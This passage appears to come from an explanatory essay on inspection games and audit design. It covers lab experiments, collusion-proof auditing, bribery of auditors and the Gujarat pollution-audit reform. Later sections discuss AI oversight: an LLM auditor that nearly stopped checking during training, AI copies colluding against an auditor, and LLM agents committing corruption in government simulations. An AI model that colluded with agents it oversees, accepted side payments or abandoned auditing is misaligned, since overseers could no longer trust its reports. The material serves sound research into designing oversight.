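Rauhut and Junker also tested the prediction with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Two members of each group of four could steal from each other, and each of the other two could inspect one of them. A theft gained the thief 5 and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft, so the predicted theft rate was 50%. The fine was 6 for 15 periods and 25 for another 15, with the lower fine first in half the sessions and the higher fine first in the others. Groups changed every period. The ranges below cover the middle half of the rates across periods.

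| | Prediction | Sessions that raised the fine | Sessions that lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, fine of 6 | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, fine of 25 | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, fine of 6 | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, fine of 25 | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

The larger fine reduced inspections, as predicted, but by much less than the model implies. It also reduced theft, which contradicts the model, and this effect was stronger. People were far from playing best responses. In the sessions that raised the fine, inspectors at first checked about half the time, which made the expected fine about 3. Everybody should have stolen, but more than a third of decisions were honest. With the larger fine, the expected fine was nearly 9 and nobody should have stolen. Simulated agents whose decisions were about half random reproduced these rates well, though Rauhut and Junker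 acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise they chose.

The model's other main prediction had more support. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, gave 200 people a similar game and varied how much inspectors gained from catching a thief. Stronger incentives reduced theft, as the formula $c/b$ implies, but they also increased the inspection rate, which should have stayed the same in equilibrium. In both experiments, people responded to their own incentives more than the equilibrium predicts.

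People who meet repeatedly can do better than the equilibrium of a single round. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015) put 178 people in 89 fixed pairs, each with an employer and an employee, for at least 70 rounds. Work cost the employee 15 points and brought in 40. The wage was 20, and an inspection cost 15 but let the employer withhold the wage from an employee who shirked. In the single-round equilibrium, the employer inspects 75% of the time and the employee shirks 75% of the time. Other versions of the game also let the employer spend up to 5 points a round to take 3 points from the employee, or give the employee 3, for each point spent.

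| Employer's extra option | Inspection | Shirking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 46% |
| Punish, only after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
| Punish at any time | 55% | 29% |
| Reward, only after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Reward at any time | 32% | 15% |

In a single round, a selfish employer would never pay to punish or reward anyone, so the single-round prediction is the same in every row. But in a repeated game, the prospect of future punishment or reward can support other equilibria. The threat of punishment seems to have mattered more than punishment itself. When punishment required an inspection, 50% of employees whom the employer caught but didn't punish shirked again in the next round, compared with 48% of those who received the maximum punishment.

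Rewards may not work as well in ordinary audits. These employers learned from their own payoffs whether the employee had worked, so they could reward good work without inspecting it. An auditor who can't tell a clean job from a dirty one without checking would have to pay for an inspection first, as in the row where shirking stayed at 29% and inspections at 76%.

### When AI systems are on both sides

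Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the inspection game to a pair of language models. A solver produces an answer, and an auditor decides whether to send it for a more expensive review. The solver earns $r_A$ unless a review finds the answer misaligned, in which case it earns $r_M$. It also gets an additional benefit $\Omega$ from a misaligned answer, because ordinary training can reward answers that are persuasive but wrong. The auditor earns $r_{\text{catch}}$ for a correct catch and pays $r_{\text{audit}}$ for each review and $r_{\text{fp}}$ for a false alarm. The mixed equilibrium is

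$$p_{\text{audit}}=\frac{\Omega}{r_A-r_M},\qquad 1-p_{\text{align}}=\frac{r_{\text{audit}}+r_{\text{fp}}}{r_{\text{catch}}+r_{\text{fp}}}.$$

With $\Omega=2$, a penalty gap of 20, a catch worth 5, a review cost of 1 and no charge for false alarms, these give the familiar audit rate of 10% and violation rate of 20%. A false-alarm charge of 1 has the same effect as the bonus for clean jobs and raises the violation rate to 33%. None of this requires the models to reason about rewards. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only when training makes that behaviour more likely.

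The proposed solution is to keep changing the rewards. Ideally the solver would be aligned and the auditor would rarely need to check, but this state isn't an equilibrium. Because models adapt gradually, a controller might keep them near this state by adjusting the rewards before they drift away. In the experiment, the controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, let both models train on it, scored the result and chose again. It gave 1 for a correct answer that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for an error that the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an error that the auditor missed.

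Both models were copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The solver either wrote a Python program or declined, and the auditor either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or declined. On 200 held-out tasks with eight samples each, wrong programs fell from 61.9% of all samples to 28.6% under the changing rewards. Their share ended at 59.8% and 60.8% under two fixed sets of rewards, and at 62.2% when only the solver trained.

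Auditing collapsed in one of the fixed sets. Partway through training, the auditor was declining to write a test 99.7% of the time, so almost every error went through. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the rewards gave too little incentive to keep checking once correct programs became common. This fits the step of the cycle in which auditing stops being worthwhile. But auditing should then have resumed, because nearly 60% of the samples on held-out tasks were still wrong at the end. If the auditor's tests missed most bugs, auditing might not have been worthwhile even at that error rate. The training method may also have kept auditing from recovering, since it compares eight responses to the same program, and the comparison provides little information about auditing if nearly all eight decline to write a test.

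The improvement under changing rewards came largely from the solver declining more often, and the auditor caught fewer errors than under one of the fixed reward sets. The solver tended to decline tasks it was more likely to fail. When the experimenters forced it to answer, 86% of its programs failed on the tasks it would have declined, compared with 58% on all tasks. On 400 newer problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks, wrong programs made up 56.75% of samples, compared with 84% under the better fixed rewards. But the solver produced fewer correct programs overall, and its total score was lower than the untrained model's. Each set-up had only one training run, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

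Agarwal and colleagues also propose a procedure that works like a commitment. A judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags, plus a random fraction $\rho$ of the others. The random draw happens after both models have acted, and neither model sees it. An auditor that never flags anything therefore can't hide errors completely, and training can penalise it for the errors that the random reviews expose.

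Random review deters violations only if the penalty is large enough and the judge accurate enough. With a perfect judge and the numbers from the running example, $\rho$ has to exceed 10%. Suppose the judge instead condemns 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, and the auditor flags nothing. A bad answer then adds only $20\rho\,(0.8-0.1)=14\rho$ to the expected penalty, so $\rho$ has to exceed about 14%. An auditor that flags good answers more often than bad ones would weaken deterrence further, because the judge would wrongly condemn more good answers.

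## Auditing many agents at once

So far the auditor has watched one pair or one employee at a time. When it watches many teams, the chance that it checks one team can depend on what the others do, so the same audit policy can have several equilibria.

Suppose C buys software from 100 teams like A and B. Half of them have run a basic security check and half a full one. C pays 1 for software with a basic check, which is worth 3 to it, and 2 for software with a full check, which is worth 4. If C relies on a full check that never took place, the software is worth 0. C can audit a claim at a cost of 1. A team caught falsely claiming a full check keeps its payment of 2 but pays a fine of 4. If the chance of an audit is $p$, a team that ran only a basic check earns $2-4p$ on average by lying and 1 by being honest, so it earns more by lying when $p$ is below 1/4.

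C announces that it will audit 20 of the claims to a full check, chosen at random.

| | Every team is honest | Every basic-check team lies |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to a full check | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of an audit | 40% | 20% |
| Average earnings from a lie | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| C's gain per team, after audit costs | 1.80 | 0.20 |

Both columns are equilibria. Each extra liar adds a claim that C might check instead of the others, which makes lying safer for everybody. The tipping point is 30 liars, where there are 80 claims and the audit rate is exactly 25%. Teams would learn to stay honest if they started out mostly honest, and to lie if they started out mostly lying.

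C needs at least 26 audits to rule out the worst-case equilibrium, in which it loses 160 compared with the honest one. Honesty is already an equilibrium with 20 audits, or even 13, so a designer who checks only for that could choose too few.

### Designing for the worst-case equilibrium

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) look for the audit policy with the best worst-case equilibrium. One of their examples is the US Supplemental Security Income programme, which makes monthly payments only to applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets and can't afford to verify every claim.

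The model has so many agents that no single one affects the totals. Each agent has a private type, such as its level of assets, and reports a type that may be false. The principal pays more for higher reports and commits to an audit rate for each possible report. An audit always exposes a lie, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment. The agents then settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the principal.

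C's software purchases use the numbers of a two-type example from the paper. If C commits to a rate instead of a number of audits, liars no longer protect each other. C's gain per team is

$$V_{\text{lie}}=\tfrac12(0-2+4p-p)+\tfrac12(4-2-p)=p$$

if every basic-check team lies, and

$$V_{\text{honest}}=\tfrac12(3-1)+\tfrac12(4-2-p)=2-\tfrac p2$$

if they are all honest.

| Audit rate for full-check claims | Basic-check teams | C's gain per team |
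|---|---|---|
| 20% | Lie | 0.20 |
| Exactly 25% | Are indifferent | Between 0.25 and 1.875 |
| 26% | Are honest | 1.87 |
| 35% | Are honest | 1.825 |
| 100% | Are honest | 1.50 |

No rate is optimal. At any rate above 25%, C could do slightly better by moving closer to 25%. But at exactly 25%, a lie earns the same as the truth, so all the basic-check teams might lie and leave C with 0.25. C can therefore guarantee itself an amount as close to 1.875 as it likes, but not 1.875 itself. A designer who assumed that indifferent teams tell the truth would choose exactly 25%, which is the only rate where the outcome depends on that assumption.

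Das and colleagues therefore settle for a policy within a small margin of the best possible result. Teams that learn from reward may need a larger margin. At a 26% audit rate, a lie earns 0.96 on average instead of 1, but each lie earns either 2 or −2, so a team would have to lie roughly 1,900 times before the random error in its average shrank to the 0.04 difference. At 35%, a lie earns 0.6 on average, and about 23 lies would shrink the error to the 0.4 difference. The higher rate lowers C's payoff by only 0.045 per team, which seems worthwhile.

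With more than two types, the number of possible policies is much larger, but the agents' behaviour has a simple structure. What a liar earns depends on its claim and not on its true type. All agents therefore compare their honest payment with the same number, the earnings from the most profitable lie:

$$\hat u=\max_k\left[\text{pay}(k)-p_k\,\text{pen}(k)\right].$$

A type lies if its honest payment is below $\hat u$ and tells the truth if it is above. Suppose C adds a third grade of security check that pays 3, with a fine of 5 for claiming it falsely. If C audits 10% of middle claims and 25% of top claims, a false middle claim earns 1.6 on average and a false top claim earns 1.75. Teams entitled to 1 then claim the top grade, while those entitled to 2 or 3 are honest.

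This lets Das and colleagues search for a nearly optimal policy as follows:

1. Choose a cutoff below which types will lie, and the single claim that all liars will make.
2. Choose what the lie will earn, $u$, between the honest payments just below and just above the cutoff. An audit rate of $(\text{pay}(k)-u)/\text{pen}(k)$ makes claim $k$ worth exactly $u$ to a liar. Audit the other claims above the cutoff slightly more often than this formula requires, so that liars avoid them, and never audit claims below the cutoff, because nobody makes them falsely.
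3. Test only values of $u$ near the two ends of its range, because the principal's gain changes linearly with $u$.
4. Repeat this for every combination of cutoff and claim, and keep the policy with the best result.

With 100 possible reports, this means testing 10,100 policies, which a computer can do almost instantly. The best policy sometimes allows lying. In a simulation with three types, when most agents had the highest type, the principal did best by letting all the others claim it too, because enforcing honesty would have required too many audits. Das and colleagues also find that the best policy for the principal is stricter than the one that maximises welfare, because a lie costs the principal more than it costs everyone together, since the liar keeps any overpayment.

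As with a single agent, a larger fine never hurts a principal that commits to its audit rates. If C doubles the fine to 8, any rate above 12.5% keeps the teams honest, and C's gain can approach 1.9375.

Das and colleagues also consider a principal that doesn't know how common each type is. The principal treats the candidate policies as arms of a bandit, and its regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. But the algorithm halves its safety margin every round, so after 20 rounds the margin is about a millionth of its original size. This is harmless only if the agents respond exactly to the announced rates. Agents still learning from their own rewards could not detect such a small difference.

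### Audits that respond to the reports

C could also announce a rule in advance that sets its audit rates based on the claims it receives. For example, it could audit exactly 25% of full-check claims if half the teams make one, and every claim otherwise. If any noticeable share of basic-check teams lied, more than half the teams would claim a full check and C would audit them all. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, and C gets exactly 1.875.

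Fixed rates can approach this result. Das and colleagues prove that adjusting the rates in response to the reports brings no further gain as long as, between any report and a higher one, the payment rises by at least as large a proportion as the penalty. Here the payment doubles from 1 to 2 while the penalty for a false claim rises by only a third, from 3 to 4, so the condition holds. It also holds whenever the penalty is a multiple of the payment plus a fixed amount. Each agent is too small to change the totals, so it reacts to the rates it faces as it would to fixed ones. A responsive rule can therefore remove bad equilibria but can't create better ones, and fixed rates slightly above the threshold already remove the bad ones.

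The responsive rule is also fragile because it requires C to know the true share of full-check teams and to punish any departure from it. If each of 100 teams had a 50% chance of having run a full check, exactly 50 would have run one only about 8% of the time. The rest of the time, C would audit every claim even though every team was honest.

Responding to the reports is more useful when there is a hard limit on the number of audits. C could carry out 13 audits if 50 teams claim a full check and 26 if all 100 do, but its budget would still have to cover 26. Das and colleagues show that if the budget allows no more audits than a certain threshold, everyone claiming the highest type is an equilibrium under every policy that stays within the budget. The threshold is the pay gap between the top two types, divided by the top penalty and multiplied by the number of agents, which is 25 in this example.

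Tan and Yim (2011), in *Deterrence Effect of Auditing Rules*, ran a laboratory test of a "bounded" audit rule, which takes the auditor's budget into account. They report that it can deter as much tax evasion as a constant audit rate does, but on a smaller budget. The rule can create additional equilibria, including a bad one, but people don't necessarily end up there. In another experiment with a bounded rule, telling participants how the audit odds worked did not reduce compliance, and compliance was even higher in a version with several equilibria.

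### Comparing one agent's report with another's

An auditor can also use each agent's report to decide whether to check the others. Suppose two teams have each done a job that did 10 units of harm to C, and each must pay 1 to C for every unit it reports. The auditor can check one team, which then pays 1.5 for each unit it hid. The teams don't communicate, and each can report any amount up to 10.

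| Whom the auditor checks | What the teams report in equilibrium | Average payment per team |
|---|---|---|
| A random team | 0 | 7.5 |
| The team with the lower report, or a random one if they tie | 10 | 10 |
| The team with the lower report, or nobody if they tie | Any amount from 0 to 10, the same for both | 0 to 10 |

Under random audits, hiding a unit saves 1 and costs only 0.75 on average, so both teams hide everything. The second rule also audits one team, but it picks the one that reports less. If both report 4, each pays 8.5 on average. A team that reports slightly more than 4 avoids the audit and pays a little over 4. Each team therefore has a reason to report more than the other until both report the full 10.

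The third rule looks similar but removes this pressure, because two teams that both report 0 are safe. A team that reported more than its rival would pay more without becoming any safer, and a team that reported less would certainly be audited. Any matching pair of reports is therefore stable, and in the worst equilibrium both teams report 0 and C receives nothing. *Tax compliance as a coordination game* (Alm and McKee, 2004) analyses tax evasion in a similar way. What a taxpayer should report depends on what others report, so a group may be able to coordinate on low reports.

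*Regulatory enforcement with competitive endogenous audit mechanisms* (Gilpatric, Vossler and McKee, 2011) develops and tests two rules that make agents compete to comply. One compares the information agents disclose, and the other compares imperfect signals of how hard they try to comply. In experiments on pollution, competitive audits led to higher reported emissions than random audits with the same resources, but didn't change actual emissions. In the example, C would collect more compensation but suffer the same harm.

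Agents can also compete over time. Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu (2015), in *Using competition to stimulate regulatory compliance*, propose a tournament in which agents comply to avoid being targeted for future audits. Their model allows agents to do different amounts of the regulated activity. With such differences, simply comparing reports can direct audits at an honest agent. If one team caused a harm of 2 and the other a harm of 10, the first could report honestly and still attract every audit, while the second reported slightly more than 2 and hid the rest.

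Even when the teams are equal, the competitive rule depends on them acting separately. If both report 0, each pays 7.5 on average instead of 10, so they would gain by forming a cartel against the auditor. A team that broke the agreement by reporting slightly more than 0 would save 7.5 once, but it would lose 2.5 in every later period if both teams then reported honestly forever. The cartel can therefore last if the discount factor is at least 0.75. This threshold is higher than the price cartel's, but many software agents could meet it.

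Two copies of one model might lower their reports together without an agreement. If they always submit the same report $r$, each pays $7.5+0.25r$ on average, so learning from reward would push both reports towards 0. Cao and Hu describe the same problem for sellers who share a pricing model. An auditor that compares agents should therefore check that their reports vary independently, and should sometimes audit even when all the reports agree.

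### Exclusion instead of fines

Some organisations can't fine their members. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) considers a planner that repeatedly gives one resource, such as time on a shared computer, to one of $K$ agents. In each round every agent has a private value for it between 0 and 1, drawn from the agent's own fixed distribution. The agents know each other's distributions, but the planner doesn't know any of them. It can audit the winner to learn the true value, but it can't take the resource back. Its only punishment is to exclude a liar from all later rounds. Regret here is the highest value in each round minus the winner's value, summed over all rounds.

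Under a simple rule, the planner gives the resource to the agent with the highest reported value and audits that agent with a fixed probability $p$. An agent gains at most 1 by lying, so lying is not worthwhile for anyone who expects to gain more than $1/p$ from future rounds. Over $T$ rounds, the planner makes $pT$ audits on average, and its regret is at most $K(K-1)/p$ in every equilibrium.

AdaAudit, the mechanism Dai and colleagues propose, adjusts the audit rate to what each agent has to lose. An agent that expects to gain 0.2 per round has 200 at stake with 1,000 rounds left, so a 0.5% chance of an audit would be enough to deter it. With 10 rounds left it has 2 at stake, and the rate must rise to 50%. In the last few rounds even an audit that is sure to happen may not deter it, but the damage is limited because the planner can exclude each agent only once.

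To set these rates, the planner has to estimate what each agent would gain, and the agents might distort the estimate. AdaAudit uses only how often an agent wins:

1. The planner audits an agent every time it wins until it has an estimate $\hat q$ of the agent's share of wins.
2. It then asks all the agents whether the estimate is wrong. If it is too high, the planner will audit that agent too rarely, so its rivals have a reason to raise a flag. If it is too low, the planner will audit the agent too often, and the agent itself has a reason to object.
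3. Any flag sends the planner back to estimating. Otherwise it audits the agent's later wins with probability
$$\hat p=\min\left(\frac{4(1+K^2)}{(T-t)\,\hat q\,c},\,1\right),$$
where $t$ is the current round and $c$ is a minimum value that at least one agent always places on the resource.
4. If an audit finds that the winner exaggerated, the planner excludes it and estimates everyone else's share again.

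Dai and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium in which regret is at most $K^2$, however long the game lasts, and the average number of audits grows only as $K^3\log T/c$. In that equilibrium, agents flag only estimates that are wrong by more than a factor of four.

The constants matter in short games. With three equally successful agents and $c=0.5$, the audit probability is 240 divided by the number of rounds left. If the estimates are exact, AdaAudit runs about 1,100 audits in 10,000 rounds and about 2,200 in a million, plus those needed for estimation. Running the same number of audits at a fixed rate would limit regret to about 53 in the shorter game and 2,700 in the longer one, compared with 9 for AdaAudit.

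Dai and colleagues also show that, in some cases, any mechanism that averages fewer audits than a certain constant has regret that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{T/\log T}$.

AdaAudit keeps its guarantees if agents can distort an audit's result by up to a fixed amount, because they all exaggerate by that amount and their ranking stays the same. Random errors are more damaging. If an audit gives an arbitrary result with probability $\epsilon$, the regret bound gains a term proportional to $\epsilon K^3T\log T/c$, and the guarantees hold only for an approximate equilibrium. In the shorter game above, a 1% error rate would produce about 11 wrong results. If those errors made honest winners look like liars, the planner could exclude all three agents well before the end.

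The fixed-rate rule has one advantage over AdaAudit, because its guarantee covers every equilibrium and AdaAudit's covers only one. AdaAudit's flags can create other equilibria. If two agents flagged every estimate, neither could stop the re-estimation by changing its own behaviour, and with perfect audits an honest winner loses nothing when audited. The agents would have no reason to stop flagging, and the planner would audit the winner of every round.

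## When the auditor can be paid to stay silent

So far the auditor has always reported what it found. But A and B could pay it to keep quiet, just as A paid B to accept the dirty way.

The pair again gains 2 by doing the job the dirty way and pays a fine of 20 if the auditor reports it. The auditor has committed to checking 12% of jobs, so the expected fine is 2.4. This is more than the gain, so the pair does the job cleanly.

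Suppose the auditor earns 5 for reporting a violation. A report would cost the pair 20, so any bribe between 5 and 20 leaves both sides better off than reporting would. If they split the surplus of 15 equally, the bribe is 5 + 7.5 = 12.5. A pair that expects this deal pays only 0.12 × 12.5 = 1.5 per dirty job on average, so the dirty way is profitable again. C loses 10 on every job, while the auditor checks as often as before and its records show no violations.

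The bribe works like a smaller fine that the auditor keeps. C could restore deterrence by raising the audit rate above 16% or by paying the auditor more for each report.

| Reward for a report | Surplus from silence | Bribe, equal split | Pair's average cost per dirty job | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 12.5 | 1.5 | Dirty |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 1.8 | Dirty |
| 15 | 5 | 17.5 | 2.1 | Clean |
| 20 | 0 | None | 2.4 | Clean |

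A reward of 20 leaves nothing to gain from a bribe, because the auditor would give up as much as the pair would save. C can pay this reward out of the fine. A reward of 15 also keeps the job clean, but only if the auditor gets more than a third of the surplus from a bribe. If the pair could bargain the auditor down to the lowest bribe it would accept, the reward would have to be at least 2/0.12, or about 16.7.

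### Invented violations

A large reward gives the auditor a reason to forge evidence if it can, because it then earns 20 from any audit, whatever the pair did. If the auditor always reports a violation, the pair expects to pay 2.4 per job whether it works cleanly or not, so it earns 2 more by working the dirty way. Even occasional forgery weakens deterrence: if the auditor invents a violation in a share $f$ of its audits of clean jobs, working cleanly saves the pair only $2.4(1-f)$, so deterrence fails once $f$ exceeds one sixth.

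Going back to a reward of 5 doesn't help, because the auditor can threaten a clean pair with a false report. The pair would pay up to 20 to avoid the report, and an equal split gives 12.5, the same amount a guilty pair pays for silence.

C therefore needs evidence from someone else. Suppose an independent inspector re-checks 20% of the audits, and the auditor pays a penalty $P$ if its report was false. With a reward of 5, forging a violation earns 0.8 × 5 = 4 on average and costs $0.2P$, so it loses money if $P$ is above 20. Bribing the auditor to hide a violation also becomes harder, because the pair will now pay at most 16, since a re-check might still lead to the fine, and the auditor wants at least $5+0.2P$. With a penalty of 55, no bribe can benefit both sides. This works only if the pair can't bribe the inspector too.

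### What makes a contract collusion-proof

A rule is collusion-proof if the auditor and the audited cannot both gain from a secret deal. Let $w(m)$ be the auditor's pay after report $m$, and $t(m)$ what the pair then has to pay. If the truth is $v$, the rule must satisfy

$$w(v)-t(v)\;\ge\;w(m)-t(m)$$

for every other report $m$ that the auditor could make. When the auditor has found a violation and could stay silent, this says that the reward minus 20 must be at least 0.

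An auditor can forge evidence without a partner, so preventing forgery requires a separate condition. If reports are not re-checked, the auditor must not gain more from falsely reporting a violation than from honestly reporting a clean job. If the auditor earns nothing for a clean job and can forge evidence at no cost, the reward for reporting a violation would have to be 0 to prevent forgery but 20 to prevent bribery.

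Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, set out the three-party relationship that later work builds on. A principal wants a job done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent for the principal. Tirole argues that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce both supervisory effort and communication. In the model, published in a journal in 1986, the agent privately knows how favourable the conditions are. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of those conditions, which it can hide but not forge.

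For example, C orders a job that costs A and B 4 if it is easy and 7 if it is hard. Both are equally likely, and only A and B know which it is. C has to offer 7 to be sure they accept, which gives them a profit of 3 on easy jobs. When a job is easy, a supervisor can prove it half the time, and C then pays only 4. But A and B would pay the supervisor up to 3 to hide the proof, so C has to offer the supervisor 3 to reveal it.

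Whether C still gains from supervision depends on the supervisor's salary. C pays the reward on a quarter of all jobs, so it averages 0.75 per job, which is exactly what C saves on payments to A and B. A supervisor that cares only about its average income would accept a salary 0.75 lower per job, so C would keep the saving. A risk-averse supervisor would want extra pay for the uncertainty. If C can't lower the salary, the reward uses up the entire saving.

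*Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes this as a trade-off between preventing collusion and insuring the supervisor against risk. It relates the result to a later model by Tirole in which side payments have transaction costs. If the supervisor had to conceal a bribe of 3 and could enjoy only 2 of it, a reward of 2 would be enough to prevent collusion. C can also order less work when A and B say the job is hard, so that they gain less from pretending. C would then get less done than is efficient, even though nobody paid a bribe.

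C might instead tolerate bribes and pay the supervisor less, but it may gain nothing from this. If a contract leads to a predictable bribe, C can often write the same final payments into the contract and remove the reason for the secret deal. Laffont and Martimort prove a version of this principle for agents with private information who share a public good in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000).

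Rewarding an auditor for its reports doesn't stop it from taking money not to audit. In the running example, an auditor that checks 12% of jobs and finds them all clean spends 0.12 per job and never earns the reward of 20. The pair could go dirty, pay the auditor 1 per job to stop checking, and keep the other 1 of their gain. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this deal from the usual one, in which the supervisor misreports what it found. They show that the principal can ignore deals not to audit if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. One reason may be that the auditor is tempted to break the deal. Once the pair has paid and gone dirty, a single audit would earn the auditor 20 − 1 = 19.

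### Colluders who don't know each other's price

The bribe calculation assumed that both sides knew what silence was worth to the other. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, drop that assumption for agents who work under one principal. Standard theory treats such agents as acting separately, either because nobody would enforce their agreements or because the principal could prevent them at no cost. Laffont and Martimort let the agents talk and collude, but each still has private information, so a secret deal has to give its members a reason to be honest with each other. This limits what they can agree on.

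The same difficulty can protect C from a corrupt auditor. Suppose the reward is 14, and half of all auditors would also lose 4 in self-respect if they took a bribe. Those auditors need 18 to stay silent, and the rest need 14. The pair makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

| What the pair knows | What it offers | Average cost if the auditor finds a violation | Average cost per dirty job |
|---|---|---|---|
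| The auditor's price | 14 or 18, as needed | 16 | 1.92 |
| Only the odds | 14, which half the auditors refuse | 17 | 2.04 |

The dirty way is profitable in the first row and unprofitable in the second. C benefits when the pair doesn't know the auditor's price, so it has a reason to assign auditors who are strangers to the pair. An AI auditor that is a copy of the agent it audits would protect C less, because the agent could estimate the auditor's price by considering what bribe it would accept itself.

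When several agents have information in common, C can compare their reports. If two teams work in similar conditions, for example, C can become suspicious when only one says the job was hard. In a later paper, Laffont and Martimort find that C could reach full efficiency if agents with correlated information acted separately, but when the agents can collude, the best collusion-proof rule gives up some of that efficiency.

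A bribe also requires trust, because no court will enforce it. An auditor that takes 12.5 and reports the violation anyway earns another 5. If the pair then stays clean forever, the auditor loses bribes worth 1.5 per job on average, so it keeps its word only if its discount factor is at least about 0.77. If C instead drew one of 100 auditors at random for each job, this auditor would expect only 0.015 per job from the pair, and the threshold would rise to about 0.997. Random assignment loses this advantage if other pairs learn how the auditor behaved, because the auditor can then build a reputation for staying silent once paid.

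### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Companies in regulated industries often openly choose and pay their own auditors, so they don't need to bribe them in secret. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit based on three visits. Under the old system, plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors apparently skipped some measurements. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no auditor could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But auditors known for lenient reports still found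 it easier to get hired.

Duflo and colleagues measured the resulting bias by having independent engineering colleges repeat the auditors' measurements. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit in the auditors' readings, compared with 59% in the repeat readings. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

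The experiment covered 473 plants over two years, with about half randomly chosen for a reformed system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

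The reforms sharply reduced false readings. The table compares the auditors' readings with repeat readings of the same pollutants near the end of the experiment.

| How much more common the result was in audits than in repeat readings | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the limit | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 27.0 points | 8.5 points |

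The first row implies an 81% fall in false reports of compliance. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the reformed plants, so the improvement can't come only from better auditors joining the new system.

A survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network that ran the evaluation, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had evidence that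 the extreme readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. This fits how the regulator penalized plants. It issued closure warnings or cut off power for less than 10% of violations below 1.5 times the limit, but for more than 70% of those above ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues couldn't measure the separate effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks, because every reformed plant got all three and the sample was too small to test each alone. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee or pass part of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the re-checks. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, the fee wouldn't cover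 the measurements.

Accuracy pay started a year after the rest of the reform. Reported pollution at the reformed plants, which had fallen during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but it began at all the reformed plants at once, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump. The experiment also can't separate bribery from auditors' wish to be hired again, because the researchers compared readings and didn't observe secret payments.

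The reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effects might weaken over time if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors. Gujarat introduced random assignment and accuracy checks in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, but Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

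### Bribes between AI systems

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated the effect of a side payment from an AI agent to an AI supervisor. The closest is *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026), which simulates government. Language models played institutions such as a treasury or a parliament under three simplified systems of authority, labelled communist, socialist and federal. Another model searched the transcripts for corruption, and it agreed substantially with human raters on a sample of 200 segments.

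The main measure of corruption is the share of runs with at least one clear abuse of authority or corrupt exchange of value. For GPT-5 mini, this was 75% under the communist template, 42% under the federal one and 30% under the socialist one, which spread authority most widely. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 10%, 60% and 0%. Qwen3.5-4B reached 100% under all three. S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of authority matters more than the choice of model, except for models that are corrupt under every structure. However, judging by the percentages, each combination probably had only about ten runs, and GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worst under different templates. The measure also counts abuses in which nobody paid a supervisor, so it can't show whether a larger reward for honest reports would have prevented a bribe.

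Other experiments include an overseer but no bribe. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), a model reads the sellers' messages and scores them for collusion. The highest score permanently limits the sellers to messages of five characters, but they have no way to pay the overseer for a lower score. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) includes a pilot in which an auditor asks an agent whether its partner sent a complete log. The agent can lie to protect its partner, but the partner doesn't pay it for doing so.

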